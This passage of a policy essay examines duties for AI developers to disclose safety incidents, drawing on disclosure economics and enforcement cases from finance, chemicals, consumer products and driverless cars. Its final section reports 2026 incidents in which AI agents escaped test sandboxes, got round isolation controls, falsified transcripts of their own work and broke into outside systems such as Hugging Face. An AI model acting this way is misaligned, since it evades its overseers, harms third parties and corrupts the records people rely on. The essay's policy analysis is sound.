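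Over-reporting also makes it harder for the regulator to find serious results. Suppose five developers each respond to a general duty by sending 400 doubtful results a year, and the regulator has five analysts who can each examine 100 results properly. They can examine only 500 of the 2,000, so if nothing distinguishes the serious results, each has a one in four chance of a proper examination. A company could then comply with the law by including its worst result among the doubtful ones and hoping that nobody reads it.

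Vague rules do not always trouble companies. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) found that legal uncertainty harms firms when officials are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. Officials can do that only if they can see how large a departure is, and they can't see a test result that a developer keeps hidden. This may be partly why banking associations want the SEC to return to a principles-based approach to cyber incidents.

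According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on legal uncertainty, companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is clearer, and the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator that starts with a broad duty may therefore get its most cautious reports in the early years, before lawyers have worked out how little the duty requires.

### What silence can reveal

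Economists also have an argument that companies will disclose even without a penalty for silence. Suppose ten companies have tested their models for safety and scored 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each company knows its own score, but customers cannot see any of them. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume the average of 55, so the companies with higher scores would publish them. Customers would then expect the silent companies to average 30, so those with 40 and 50 would publish. That would lower the average of the rest to 20, so the company with 30 would publish, and then the company with 20. The last company gains nothing from silence, because customers can work out that its score is 10.

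Economists call this unravelling. The classic sources are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and work by Paul Milgrom from the same year. A regulator could use the same reasoning and treat a silent company as if it had the worst possible news, for example by inspecting it first.

But customers in this example know that every company has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not reduce future earnings. His explanation was that investors cannot be sure the managers have any information. Silence may mean bad news or no news, so some managers with bad news can safely say nothing. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

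The size of this effect depends on what outsiders believe. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers think that half of all companies have run the test. Companies with scores below about 41 will stay silent, because customers value a silent company as if its score were 41. If customers think that 90% of companies have run the test, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. A regulator could therefore make silence more revealing by requiring companies to say which tests they have run. This would help less with an unexpected incident, because officials do not know whether there was one.

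Silence is also ambiguous when disclosure has drawbacks. The Duke slides point out that a silent company may have fairly good news, but not good enough to outweigh the drawbacks of publishing it. An AI developer might keep a reassuring test result confidential because the details would help a rival or an intruder.

Readers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver, who then chose an action. For example, the information might be a number from 1 to 5 that the receiver tries to guess, while the sender wants a high guess. A sender with a 2 should disclose it if receivers respond to silence by guessing 1, but does better by hiding it if they guess 2.5.

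In the experiment, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, accurately predicted how receivers would act. Officials and AI companies have different stakes and experience from the players, so they may not behave in exactly the same way. But the need for feedback is worrying, because officials seldom learn what a silent company was hiding.

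Penalties can also change how officials should interpret silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm that investors can sue for hiding bad news. In the model, this risk crowds out disclosure of good news, because if a firm would normally have to reveal bad news, its silence is already reassuring and it has less need to publish good results. Similarly, a year without reports from AI developers is good evidence of safety only if they would probably have been caught hiding an incident.

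### Choosing not to know

A company can also keep bad news from the regulator by never discovering it. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), mandatory disclosure can lead a seller not to test its product. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes. Under a mandatory rule, customers take silence to mean that the seller has not tested, so it can skip testing without arousing suspicion.

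*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) extended the argument to companies that differ in how much a test costs them. Suppose a product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous, and only a test can show which. The company earns $64 million if customers know the product is safe, $16 million if they know it is dangerous and $36 million if they know nobody has tested it. These figures are invented, but they fit the paper's case where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

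If the law requires disclosure, a company that runs the test earns $40 million on average, $4 million more than if it does not. If disclosure is voluntary and half of all companies run the test, customers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. They therefore expect its product to be somewhat more dangerous than average, and it earns about $28.4 million. A company that tests earns $64 million if it publishes a good result and $28.4 million if it hides a bad one, for an average of $46.2 million. That is $17.8 million more than if it had not tested.

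A $6 million test is therefore profitable if the company may hide a bad result and unprofitable if it must disclose it. In this example the information is worth $8 million to society, so the disclosure duty prevents a worthwhile test. A $12 million test would also be profitable under voluntary disclosure, although it costs more than the information is worth.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose gives customers everything companies know, but it also leads companies to learn less. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to such duties. In that model, people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose, though buyers may need to be free to stay silent.

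*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* challenges this result, finding that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. Frontier developers resemble these owners, because earlier models and informal trials often give their staff a good idea of what a formal test would find.

In test event E, the developer decides not to run a test that might reveal a danger. Suppose the test costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of a bad result. Early warning is worth $500,000 to the developer on average, because it can fix the model before anyone else finds the flaw. Reporting a bad result would delay the release and cost $20 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $2 million. Without a disclosure duty, the developer gains $400,000 on average by testing. With the duty, a law-abiding developer would lose $1.6 million on average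 by testing, so it doesn't test.

A company willing to break the law tests anyway and hides a bad result. If the state has a 27% chance of detecting and proving the concealment and the fine is $1 million, the company expects to pay $27,000, so it still gains $373,000 from the test. The duty therefore discourages only the law-abiding company from testing. A fine as large as the EU's maximum would deter concealment, but the dishonest company would then stop testing too. Enforcing a duty to disclose results can thus lead companies to stop testing rather than to disclose.

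SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments a developer makes, so the summaries have the same weakness. A company that promised a test in its published framework and skipped it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. In the example, however, running the test costs the law-abiding company $1.6 million, and a company can avoid the penalty by promising fewer tests.

Developers also test to find faults that would annoy customers and to create records that help them defend themselves in court, so a disclosure duty is unlikely to stop much ordinary testing. It is more likely to discourage tests close to a release date and tests that matter mainly to a regulator, such as a search for signs that a model deceives its developer.

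Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control how much information companies acquire. Regulators do require some tests, but they cannot foresee every useful one. In the United States, bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is toxic. A duty to test AI models would likewise have gaps, so a company that wanted to remain ignorant could pass every required test without looking further.

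In the basic version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, removes the incentive to stay silent. Customers know they will receive compensation, so information about danger does not affect what they buy, and the company loses no sales by disclosing it. The company still benefits from testing because the results help it set prices. Strict liability works less well for catastrophic AI risks because the victims may not be customers and the damage may exceed what the company could pay.

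### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Reporting an incident can also expose an earlier offence. Suppose an AI agent escaped because the developer had broken its own safety framework. Under SB 53, breaking the framework and failing to report an incident each carry a maximum penalty of $1 million. If the company reports, it gives up the $200,000 it would gain from silence and has, say, a 90% chance of paying $1 million for breaking its framework, for an expected cost of $1.1 million. If it stays silent, it has a 27% chance of paying both penalties, for an expected cost of $540,000. So it stays silent, even though the penalty for not reporting would have been enough to make it report if it had done nothing else wrong.

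*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies laws that charge offenders who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. These laws save the state money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and they reduce offenders' risk by replacing an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

In the example, legislators could set a fixed penalty of $300,000 for a framework violation that the company reports itself. Reporting would then cost the company $500,000 in total, so it would come forward. The expected cost of a violation would be only $40,000 lower than before, so the company would have almost as much reason to follow its framework. If it paid nothing for the violation, it would have much less reason to follow the framework.

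Proposals for legal "safe harbours" for AI developers rest on the same idea, but a discount for reporting works only if the company expects a large enough penalty for staying silent. Under a general duty with a 30% chance of proof, the company in this example has a 9% chance of paying both penalties, so silence costs it $180,000 on average. Reporting costs it at least $200,000, the amount it would have gained by staying silent, even if the state forgives the violation completely.

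## How disclosure duties have been enforced in other industries

Nobody has measured how often an AI developer that hides an incident gets caught. Regulators of banks, chemicals, household products and cars have longer enforcement records, which show how they learned of hidden information, what they could then prove and how much the company paid. The disclosure duties they enforce range from a single sentence covering anything the regulator would want to know to an order that lists the types of car crash companies must report.

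### Anything the regulator would expect to hear

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated financial firms in the UK until April 2013, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over much of its work. Principle 11 of the FSA's rulebook required a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". The FCA has kept the principle in almost the same words. The principle has no list of what firms must disclose, no set form and no deadline, and its standard is objective.

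In September 2010 the FSA fined the London arm of Goldman Sachs £17.5 million. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010), US SEC staff had been investigating Abacus, an investment linked to subprime mortgages. On 29 September 2009 they served a Wells Notice, a warning that they meant to recommend enforcement action, on Fabrice Tourre, who had worked on Abacus as a banker in New York. Tourre had since moved to London, to a job that required the FSA's approval. The FSA learned of the notice only on 16 April 2010, when the SEC filed its case in court and the investigation became public.

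The FSA accepted that Goldman had not withheld the information deliberately. Several senior managers in London knew about the notice and assumed that the legal department would tell whoever needed to know. Staff in New York concentrated on the American side of the case, and nobody told the London compliance team, which would have informed the FSA. The FSA treated these failures as a breach of two further principles, on care and on adequate controls, so it did not have to show that any one person had understood the whole situation.

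Goldman also had to report the Wells Notice in the United States under a much more specific rule, which requires a securities firm to update an employee's registration form within 30 days of learning of such a notice. According to *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices*, an announcement by FINRA, which oversees American securities firms, Goldman updated Tourre's form on 3 May 2010, more than seven months after it learned of the notice. Disclosure came no sooner under the exact deadline than under Principle 11, for much the same reason. The people who knew about the notice did not tell the unit that filled in the forms. But the deadline made the breach simple to prove. The American fine was far smaller, but the FSA was also punishing poor controls, and the two regulators set fines on different scales.

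### Prudential and the defence of vagueness

The insurer Prudential chose more deliberately when to talk to the FSA. In early 2010 it was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian arm of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to fund part of the purchase with the largest share issue of its kind in UK history. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes a board meeting on 31 January at which directors agreed that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that the FSA might be the source of one. Prudential's bank advised it to approach the FSA by 3 February, but the planned date slipped several times, eventually to 1 March.

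On 12 February two directors attended their annual strategy meeting with FSA supervisors, who asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. Neither director mentioned AIA. A newspaper reported the rumour on 27 February, and Prudential told the FSA that afternoon. The FSA thought it should have known by 11 February, so the disclosure was about 16 days late. In March 2013 the FSA fined companies in the group a total of £30 million and censured the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam. The total included £16 million for the insurer's breach of Principle 11.

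Prudential argued that Principle 11 was too vague to justify a fine unless its application to the facts was clear and foreseeable. It cited FSA guidance that a firm should discuss a change of control before signing a formal agreement, and it had not yet signed one. It also argued that the deal was unlikely to succeed for most of February. The FSA answered that its guidance gave examples and did not define the limits of the duty. It considered both the probability of the deal and the size of its effects, much as the US Supreme Court did with merger talks in *Basic*.

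The FSA conceded two points that could help a company under a general duty. It accepted that it could not punish conduct that its own guidance suggested was acceptable, and that a firm is liable only if it should reasonably have realised that disclosure was necessary. Prudential took the case to a tribunal but withdrew, so no judge ruled on whether the principle was too vague.

The FSA could prove its case because Prudential had written so much down. Its board minutes and successive timetables included a date for telling the regulator, which makes it hard to argue that nobody at Prudential thought the regulator would want to know.

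The investigation also uncovered an older omission by accident. Prudential had bid for AIA in 2009 and had told the FSA at the time that it had not. The FSA learned the details on 30 December 2011, and might never have done so if Prudential had not mentioned the earlier bid in its defence, to show that the regulator had not minded being left out before.

### The specific rules beside Principle 11

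The FCA's handbook supplements its general disclosure duty with rules that require British firms to give immediate notice of listed events, such as a significant breach of FCA rules, a suspected fraud by an employee against a customer, or the start of an investigation by another authority. One rule covers anything that could seriously harm customers or the financial system, including events that "may occur in the foreseeable future". Firms must weigh the probability and severity of such events.

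The handbook also gives a partial list of what Principle 11 itself covers, including major reorganisations and significant failures of a firm's controls. From 1 June 2026, the FCA added numerical thresholds to some of these examples. A firm should tell the FCA about circumstances that may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, lead to compensation of £10 million or more, or cost each of two or more consumers over £10,000. The general duty becomes more specific over time, but a firm that stays below every threshold can still breach it.

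Much everyday enforcement of Principle 11 concerns breaches that are easy to detect. National Law Review counted 27 final notices involving the principle in a single October, mostly against companies with seemingly minor lapses, in particular consumer credit firms that had not submitted regulatory forms. The FCA knows which forms are due and can see which are missing, and in those cases it uses the general duty to punish breaches of specific ones.

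A specific duty is especially easy to enforce when the regulator has another source of data. The FCA fined Infinox Capital, a trading firm, £99,200 for failing to report transactions (*2025 fines*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS's summary, *FCA: Final Notice: Infinox Capital Limited*, 46,053 reports were missing. Infinox learned of the gap from an outside review but did not tell the FCA, which found the discrepancy itself in the data it had received.

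A regulator has much less evidence to go on when the undisclosed fact is private. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the financial firm BancTrust, £99,600 under rules for individuals worded like Principle 11. It believes he failed to disclose an American investigation, the sanction that followed, and a Venezuelan order freezing his bank accounts there. The accounts were frozen shortly before an inspection in November 2019. According to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, the FCA learned of this in January 2023 from a Spanish-language press article, and BancTrust's reply to the FCA's questions about the article did not mention the freeze. Fuenmayor has taken the case to a tribunal, so these findings are provisional.

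### Substantial risk from chemicals

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, imposes a general duty with a narrower subject. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately" tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. It need not report information it knows the EPA already has. The EPA published a policy statement on the duty in 1978. A 1991 reporting guide, archived at EPA (2015), indexes the agency's reports on earlier submissions by type of information, so a company in doubt could look up how the agency had treated similar studies.

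By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding back old studies. Companies had told the agency that its high penalties discouraged them from searching their files (EPA 1991). In February 1991 the EPA announced a one-time Compliance Audit Program, which set a fixed penalty for each late study a company handed in and let companies settle without admitting a violation (EPA 2015). The programme resembles the discounts for self-reporting that economists recommend. Several companies paid $1 million each, and since the penalty depended on the number of studies, they had probably held back many.

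DuPont, which made Teflon, took part and settled with the EPA in October 1996. But it still had unreported information about PFOA, a chemical it had used since 1951 at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it had tested pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA crossed the human placenta. The settlement memorandum that EPA (2013) posted online describes this as the first direct human evidence that it did so. DuPont had also known since 1987 that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed.

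In May 1997, the EPA used the plant's waste permit to request "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 data. Officials did not know the data existed, so they could not tell that the answer was incomplete. They received the data on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of local residents.

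### From $184 million to $10 million

The EPA calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for DuPont's failure to report the 1981 data, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 a day and another 1,495 days at an inflation-adjusted $27,500. In December 2005 the agency settled all eight of its counts against DuPont for $10.25 million, about 6% of the maximum for the 1981 data alone, and DuPont promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects. EPA (2005) described the $10.25 million as the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law.

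The memorandum explains the discount. The full daily rate applied only if DuPont's silence had "directly disrupted" the EPA's work on the risk. DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data merely confirmed animal studies it had already submitted, and no administrative judge had awarded the full daily rate under section 8(e). If DuPont won that argument, the maximum would fall by a factor of 30, to $6.1 million. DuPont could also argue that a five-year time limit barred most of the claim, which would cut the maximum to $16.6 million. If it won both arguments, the maximum would be about $553,000. The EPA expected to win but thought the risk of losing was substantial.

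The first argument is in effect about materiality. The EPA had DuPont's own test results and knew when the company had obtained them, but it still could not be confident of proving how important they were. In terms of the earlier calculation, the open standard lowered the chance of proof even after the facts had come out.

The audit programme caused a separate difficulty because the EPA had issued notices, letters and amendments over five years about what companies should report, and DuPont read some of them as a waiver for environmental contamination. The judge said she had great difficulty making sense of the documents, and the EPA feared it might recover nothing for the contaminated drinking water. Regulators who offer leniency for old omissions need to define the offer as carefully as they define the duty to disclose.

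The lawsuit over the information missing from the 1997 reply was simpler in one respect, because the EPA had to show that the data were toxicological and that DuPont had them, but not that they revealed a substantial risk. However, the EPA's guidelines suggested a penalty of only $312,300 for that count.

EPA officials also reported that, after they filed the first complaint in July 2004, other companies submitted significantly more section 8(e) reports and volunteered more information that fell below the reporting threshold. The memorandum gives no numbers, and the officials were defending their settlement, so this is only modest evidence that companies paid attention to a single well-publicised case.

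### Defects in consumer products

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act combines specific and general duties more evenly. Companies must report a product that breaks a safety rule, which measurement can often establish. They must also immediately report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

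The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act, defines "immediately" in its regulations as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate, but normally for no more than ten working days. The Commission also treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would know. These regulations cover points that California's SB 53 leaves open, such as how long a developer may investigate before the 15-day reporting period begins.

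In January 2023 the Commission announced that Peloton would pay a $19.065 million penalty. Peloton had received reports since December 2018 of people being pulled under the rear of its Tread+ treadmill, but it did not report the hazard until March 2021. By then it knew of more than 150 incidents involving people, pets or objects, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. The penalty also covered the sale of treadmills after Peloton had recalled them.

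Peloton's own late report exposed the breach, because the Commission could compare its date with the dates of customers' complaints. Those customers could also contact the Commission or a lawyer directly, and once a child had died, it would have been difficult for Peloton to hide the problem indefinitely. A company with fewer and milder complaints is more likely never to have to explain when it first knew about a problem.

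### Crashes of automated vehicles

The most specific of these duties comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, issued in June 2021. It requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before impact. Under the original terms, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report within ten days. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a pedestrian was involved.

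On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash promptly, but its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did not mention the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

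The order settled whether and when Cruise had to report, but Cruise still had to decide how much to disclose. The car's cameras had recorded everything, so anyone who saw the full video could tell that the written account was incomplete. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had intended to show officials the video in meetings without explaining it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

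Cruise faced larger consequences than the money it had to pay. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld the same information from the department. Cruise disputed this. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The road-safety agency relaxed the order in 2025. From June, companies had five days to report a serious crash, and they had to report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. Specific duties are easy to loosen because officials can change each number separately.

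### How the breaches came to light

| Duty and company | How the breach came to light | From breach to penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 11, Goldman Sachs | The SEC filed a public complaint | About 1 year | £17.5 million, partly for poor controls |
| Principle 11, Prudential | A newspaper reported the planned takeover | About 3 years | £30 million across the group |
| Section 8(e), DuPont | A lawyer suing the company sent its documents to the EPA | 24 years | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for projects |
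| Section 15(b), Peloton | The company reported late, after many injuries | About 4 years | $19.065 million, partly for selling recalled products |
| Crash order, Cruise | Video contradicted the written reports | About 1 year | $1.5 million, plus $500,000 in the criminal case |

The table does not support ranking the duties by how well they work. The two largest breaches of open standards led to large penalties and the most specific duty led to the smallest, but penalties depend on the maximum in each law, the size of the company and the seriousness of the harm. The table also covers only a handful of prominent cases. The time from breach to penalty depends mostly on how long the company stayed silent. Once the EPA had DuPont's documents, it reached a settlement in less than five years.

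None of these breaches came to light through a routine inspection. The FSA met Prudential's directors and asked them about Asia, and the EPA sent DuPont a formal request, but neither regulator learned what it needed to know. Their legal powers helped more after someone else had alerted them. The FSA could then obtain board minutes. DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents during settlement talks, and officials found three more studies in them that the company should have reported.

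The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude omissions that nobody discovered. Suppose companies hide 100 dangerous facts, half of which affect people outside the company. If regulators discover 60% of those and 2% of the purely internal ones, the public record will contain 30 cases with an outside victim or witness and one without. A reader of that record would conclude that hidden facts are nearly always discovered through outsiders, and might wrongly infer that purely internal omissions are rare. Prudential's undisclosed bid of 2009 and DuPont's three extra studies were discovered only because an investigation was already under way.

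### What differs for AI

Detecting hidden problems depends most on outside complainants. DuPont had neighbours who drank the water, Peloton had injured customers and Cruise had a badly injured pedestrian. Tests and internal use of AI models seldom have such witnesses, so hidden problems there are likely to be harder to detect than in any of these industries.

AI regulators also have less experience. When the EPA sued DuPont, companies had already had guidance on section 8(e) for more than 25 years, and the FSA had published examples of what it expected firms to disclose. A developer under a new general duty could more plausibly claim that it lacked fair notice. This disadvantage should shrink as regulators publish decisions, but it is greatest in the early years, when officials most need to hear about unfamiliar failures.

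Enforcement powers also differ. The chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) that contains the chemicals law has sections on inspections, subpoenas, citizen lawsuits and employee protection. SB 53 protects employees who come forward, but California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives summaries. The older record suggests that inspection powers alone would reveal few hidden facts. Without them, though, an official who gets a tip must rely on the attorney general or a court to get records that could confirm it.

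Financial and transport regulators can also withhold permission. Prudential could not complete its takeover without the FSA's approval, and Cruise could not run driverless cars without its state permits. Developers do not need a licence to release a model in California, so the state mostly has to rely on fines. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals what several chemical companies paid under an amnesty in the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation.

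Late disclosure does more damage in AI than in the chemical industry. The EPA could still use DuPont's 1981 data in 2001, because PFOA stays in the body for years and people were still drinking it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a warning that arrives after two years may only help regulators punish the company and understand later models.

An AI regulator has two advantages over regulators in these other industries. There are only a few frontier developers, whereas financial and chemical regulators oversee thousands of companies, so a small team can get to know each developer well. Developers also run their tests on computers, which can keep timestamped records of every score, transcript and alert. Evidence of that kind made Cruise's omission easy to prove, and it could show when a developer first knew about a result, provided the law requires the developer to keep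 it.

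## How AI disclosure laws handled the incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have a much shorter record than the laws on banks or chemicals. Most of it concerns four incidents that became public from July 2026 onwards, in which AI agents interfered with somebody else's computer systems. All four resemble test event B, in which an agent enters another company's systems without hurting anyone. Whether either law covers such an event is open to argument.

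### The attack on Hugging Face

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the length of the July attack on Hugging Face at about two and a half days. According to LawAI, the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

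OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was at most 12 days after the break-in, within the 15-day limit that SB 53 sets for incidents it covers. OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. LawAI gives no date for this report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the 5-day limit in the Code of Practice. According to The Vanguard USA, the company later published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations.

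Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI had little to gain by hiding it. Its openness in July is therefore weak evidence that a developer would disclose an incident no outsider had noticed.

### California's reading of SB 53

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the statute's four categories help explain that view. The category for model weights does not fit because the agents targeted another company's platform. The category for catastrophes applies only after the harm has happened. The category for loss of control describes the event almost exactly, but it applies only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

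It is harder to decide whether the episode falls under the deception category, which does not require an injury. LawAI reports that the agents got around controls that isolated them from the internet and one another, and that some falsified transcripts of their own work. The exception for tests of deception would not apply, because OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. The remaining question is whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

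A lawyer for the state could answer by quoting OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times, and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A lawyer for OpenAI would reply that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and that a break-in at one software platform does not demonstrate a risk on that scale. A court would probably have sided with OpenAI, since "demonstrates" is a strong word. No court had to decide, because the state itself took the narrow view.

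That view may limit California in later cases. Britain's Financial Services Authority accepted that it could not punish conduct that its own guidance suggested was acceptable. A developer whose agents break into another platform could make a similar argument by citing what state officials said in 2026.

The computing threshold might also have exempted OpenAI from the duty. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If it took fewer, SB 53 did not cover that model. The law might still have covered the incident if GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was above the threshold.

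Even if SB 53 had applied, the short report it requires would have given California far less information than OpenAI volunteered. The law also allows officials to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not with other developers. Other developers had an obvious use for the details of this incident. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

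### Models, systems and the EU definition

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a model set up for some use, such as a customer-service chatbot. Legislators added the rules on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but they kept the definition of a serious incident that they had written for systems, as LawAI explains.

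The old definition suits a product in use. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses tumours, the harm to patients makes the incident serious. A model's misbehaviour in a laboratory may hurt nobody and still be an important warning about every product that companies later build on that model.

LawAI checks the attack on Hugging Face against each kind of harm in the definition. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face is not yet "critical infrastructure" under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining kind, serious harm to property, appears to cover only physical objects. On the wording of the Act alone, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack.

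The case for a duty to report therefore depends on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, both of which include serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI defends this wider reading by citing the EU Court of Justice's settled rule of interpreting a provision by its objectives and context as well as its wording. Incident reports are meant to help officials assess systemic risk and rely less on what companies choose to tell them, and leaving out cyberattacks by models would defeat that purpose.

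The Act's limit to models on the EU market caused another difficulty, since OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to trigger the duty, because the definition covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly". The report then had to cover the internal model too, since one that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information". This argument depends on timing, because OpenAI released Sol between the start of the incident and the break-in, and whether that put it on the market in time is a technical question. Some legal writers think the timing matters less, because a model intended for the market must comply from the start of its development.

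If OpenAI had run the same test in the spring using only the internal model, the agents could have done the same damage to Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply at all.

It is also unclear how much Article 55 influenced OpenAI's decision to report, since the company had other possible reasons. It had signed the Code, which states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission has told signatories they can count on "increased trust". Hugging Face also already knew about the attack. A company without these reasons might have relied on the Act's narrow wording and not reported.

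### RubyGems, the Australian portal and Anthropic

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that this incident came to light after the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. This was the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. The attorney general says OpenAI discovered it after the attack on Hugging Face, so the company cannot have known about it before July. OpenAI then took a month to write to the Australian government, so officials there heard in August at the earliest. OpenAI has not said whether it told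 the AI Office.

Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The announcement came no more than ten days after OpenAI's.

The table compares the legal position in each case. The SB 53 column applies the state's reading of the Hugging Face attack to the other three cases. The "general duty" is a hypothetical duty to report anything material to safety.

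| Incident | SB 53 | EU rules | General duty | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Probably no report due | Arguable. OpenAI did not report. | Probably applied once OpenAI knew | When OpenAI found out, and whether the models were on the EU market |
| Australian portal, June | Probably no report due | Arguable, since the data are not physical property | Probably applied, though OpenAI could dispute the importance of the breach | Whether OpenAI told the AI Office |
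| Hugging Face, July | No report due, according to the state | OpenAI reported, although the Act's own definition fits poorly | Applied | When OpenAI told the AI Office, and what its staff had noticed before the attack |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, announced in July | Probably no report due | Arguable | Applied once Anthropic knew | When Anthropic found out, and whether it told the AI Office |

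The Australian breach shows how a dispute over materiality might go. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and that the state cites the Australian breach in reply. If the stolen data were routine statistics, OpenAI could call the breach minor. But an official who heard about it promptly would have learned that OpenAI's agents were getting into government systems, which matters whatever they found there.

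### Were the lists too specific, or the thresholds too high?

SB 53 probably did not require developers to report any of these incidents. This may be because legislators cannot list every danger in advance, or because they listed the right danger but set the threshold too high.

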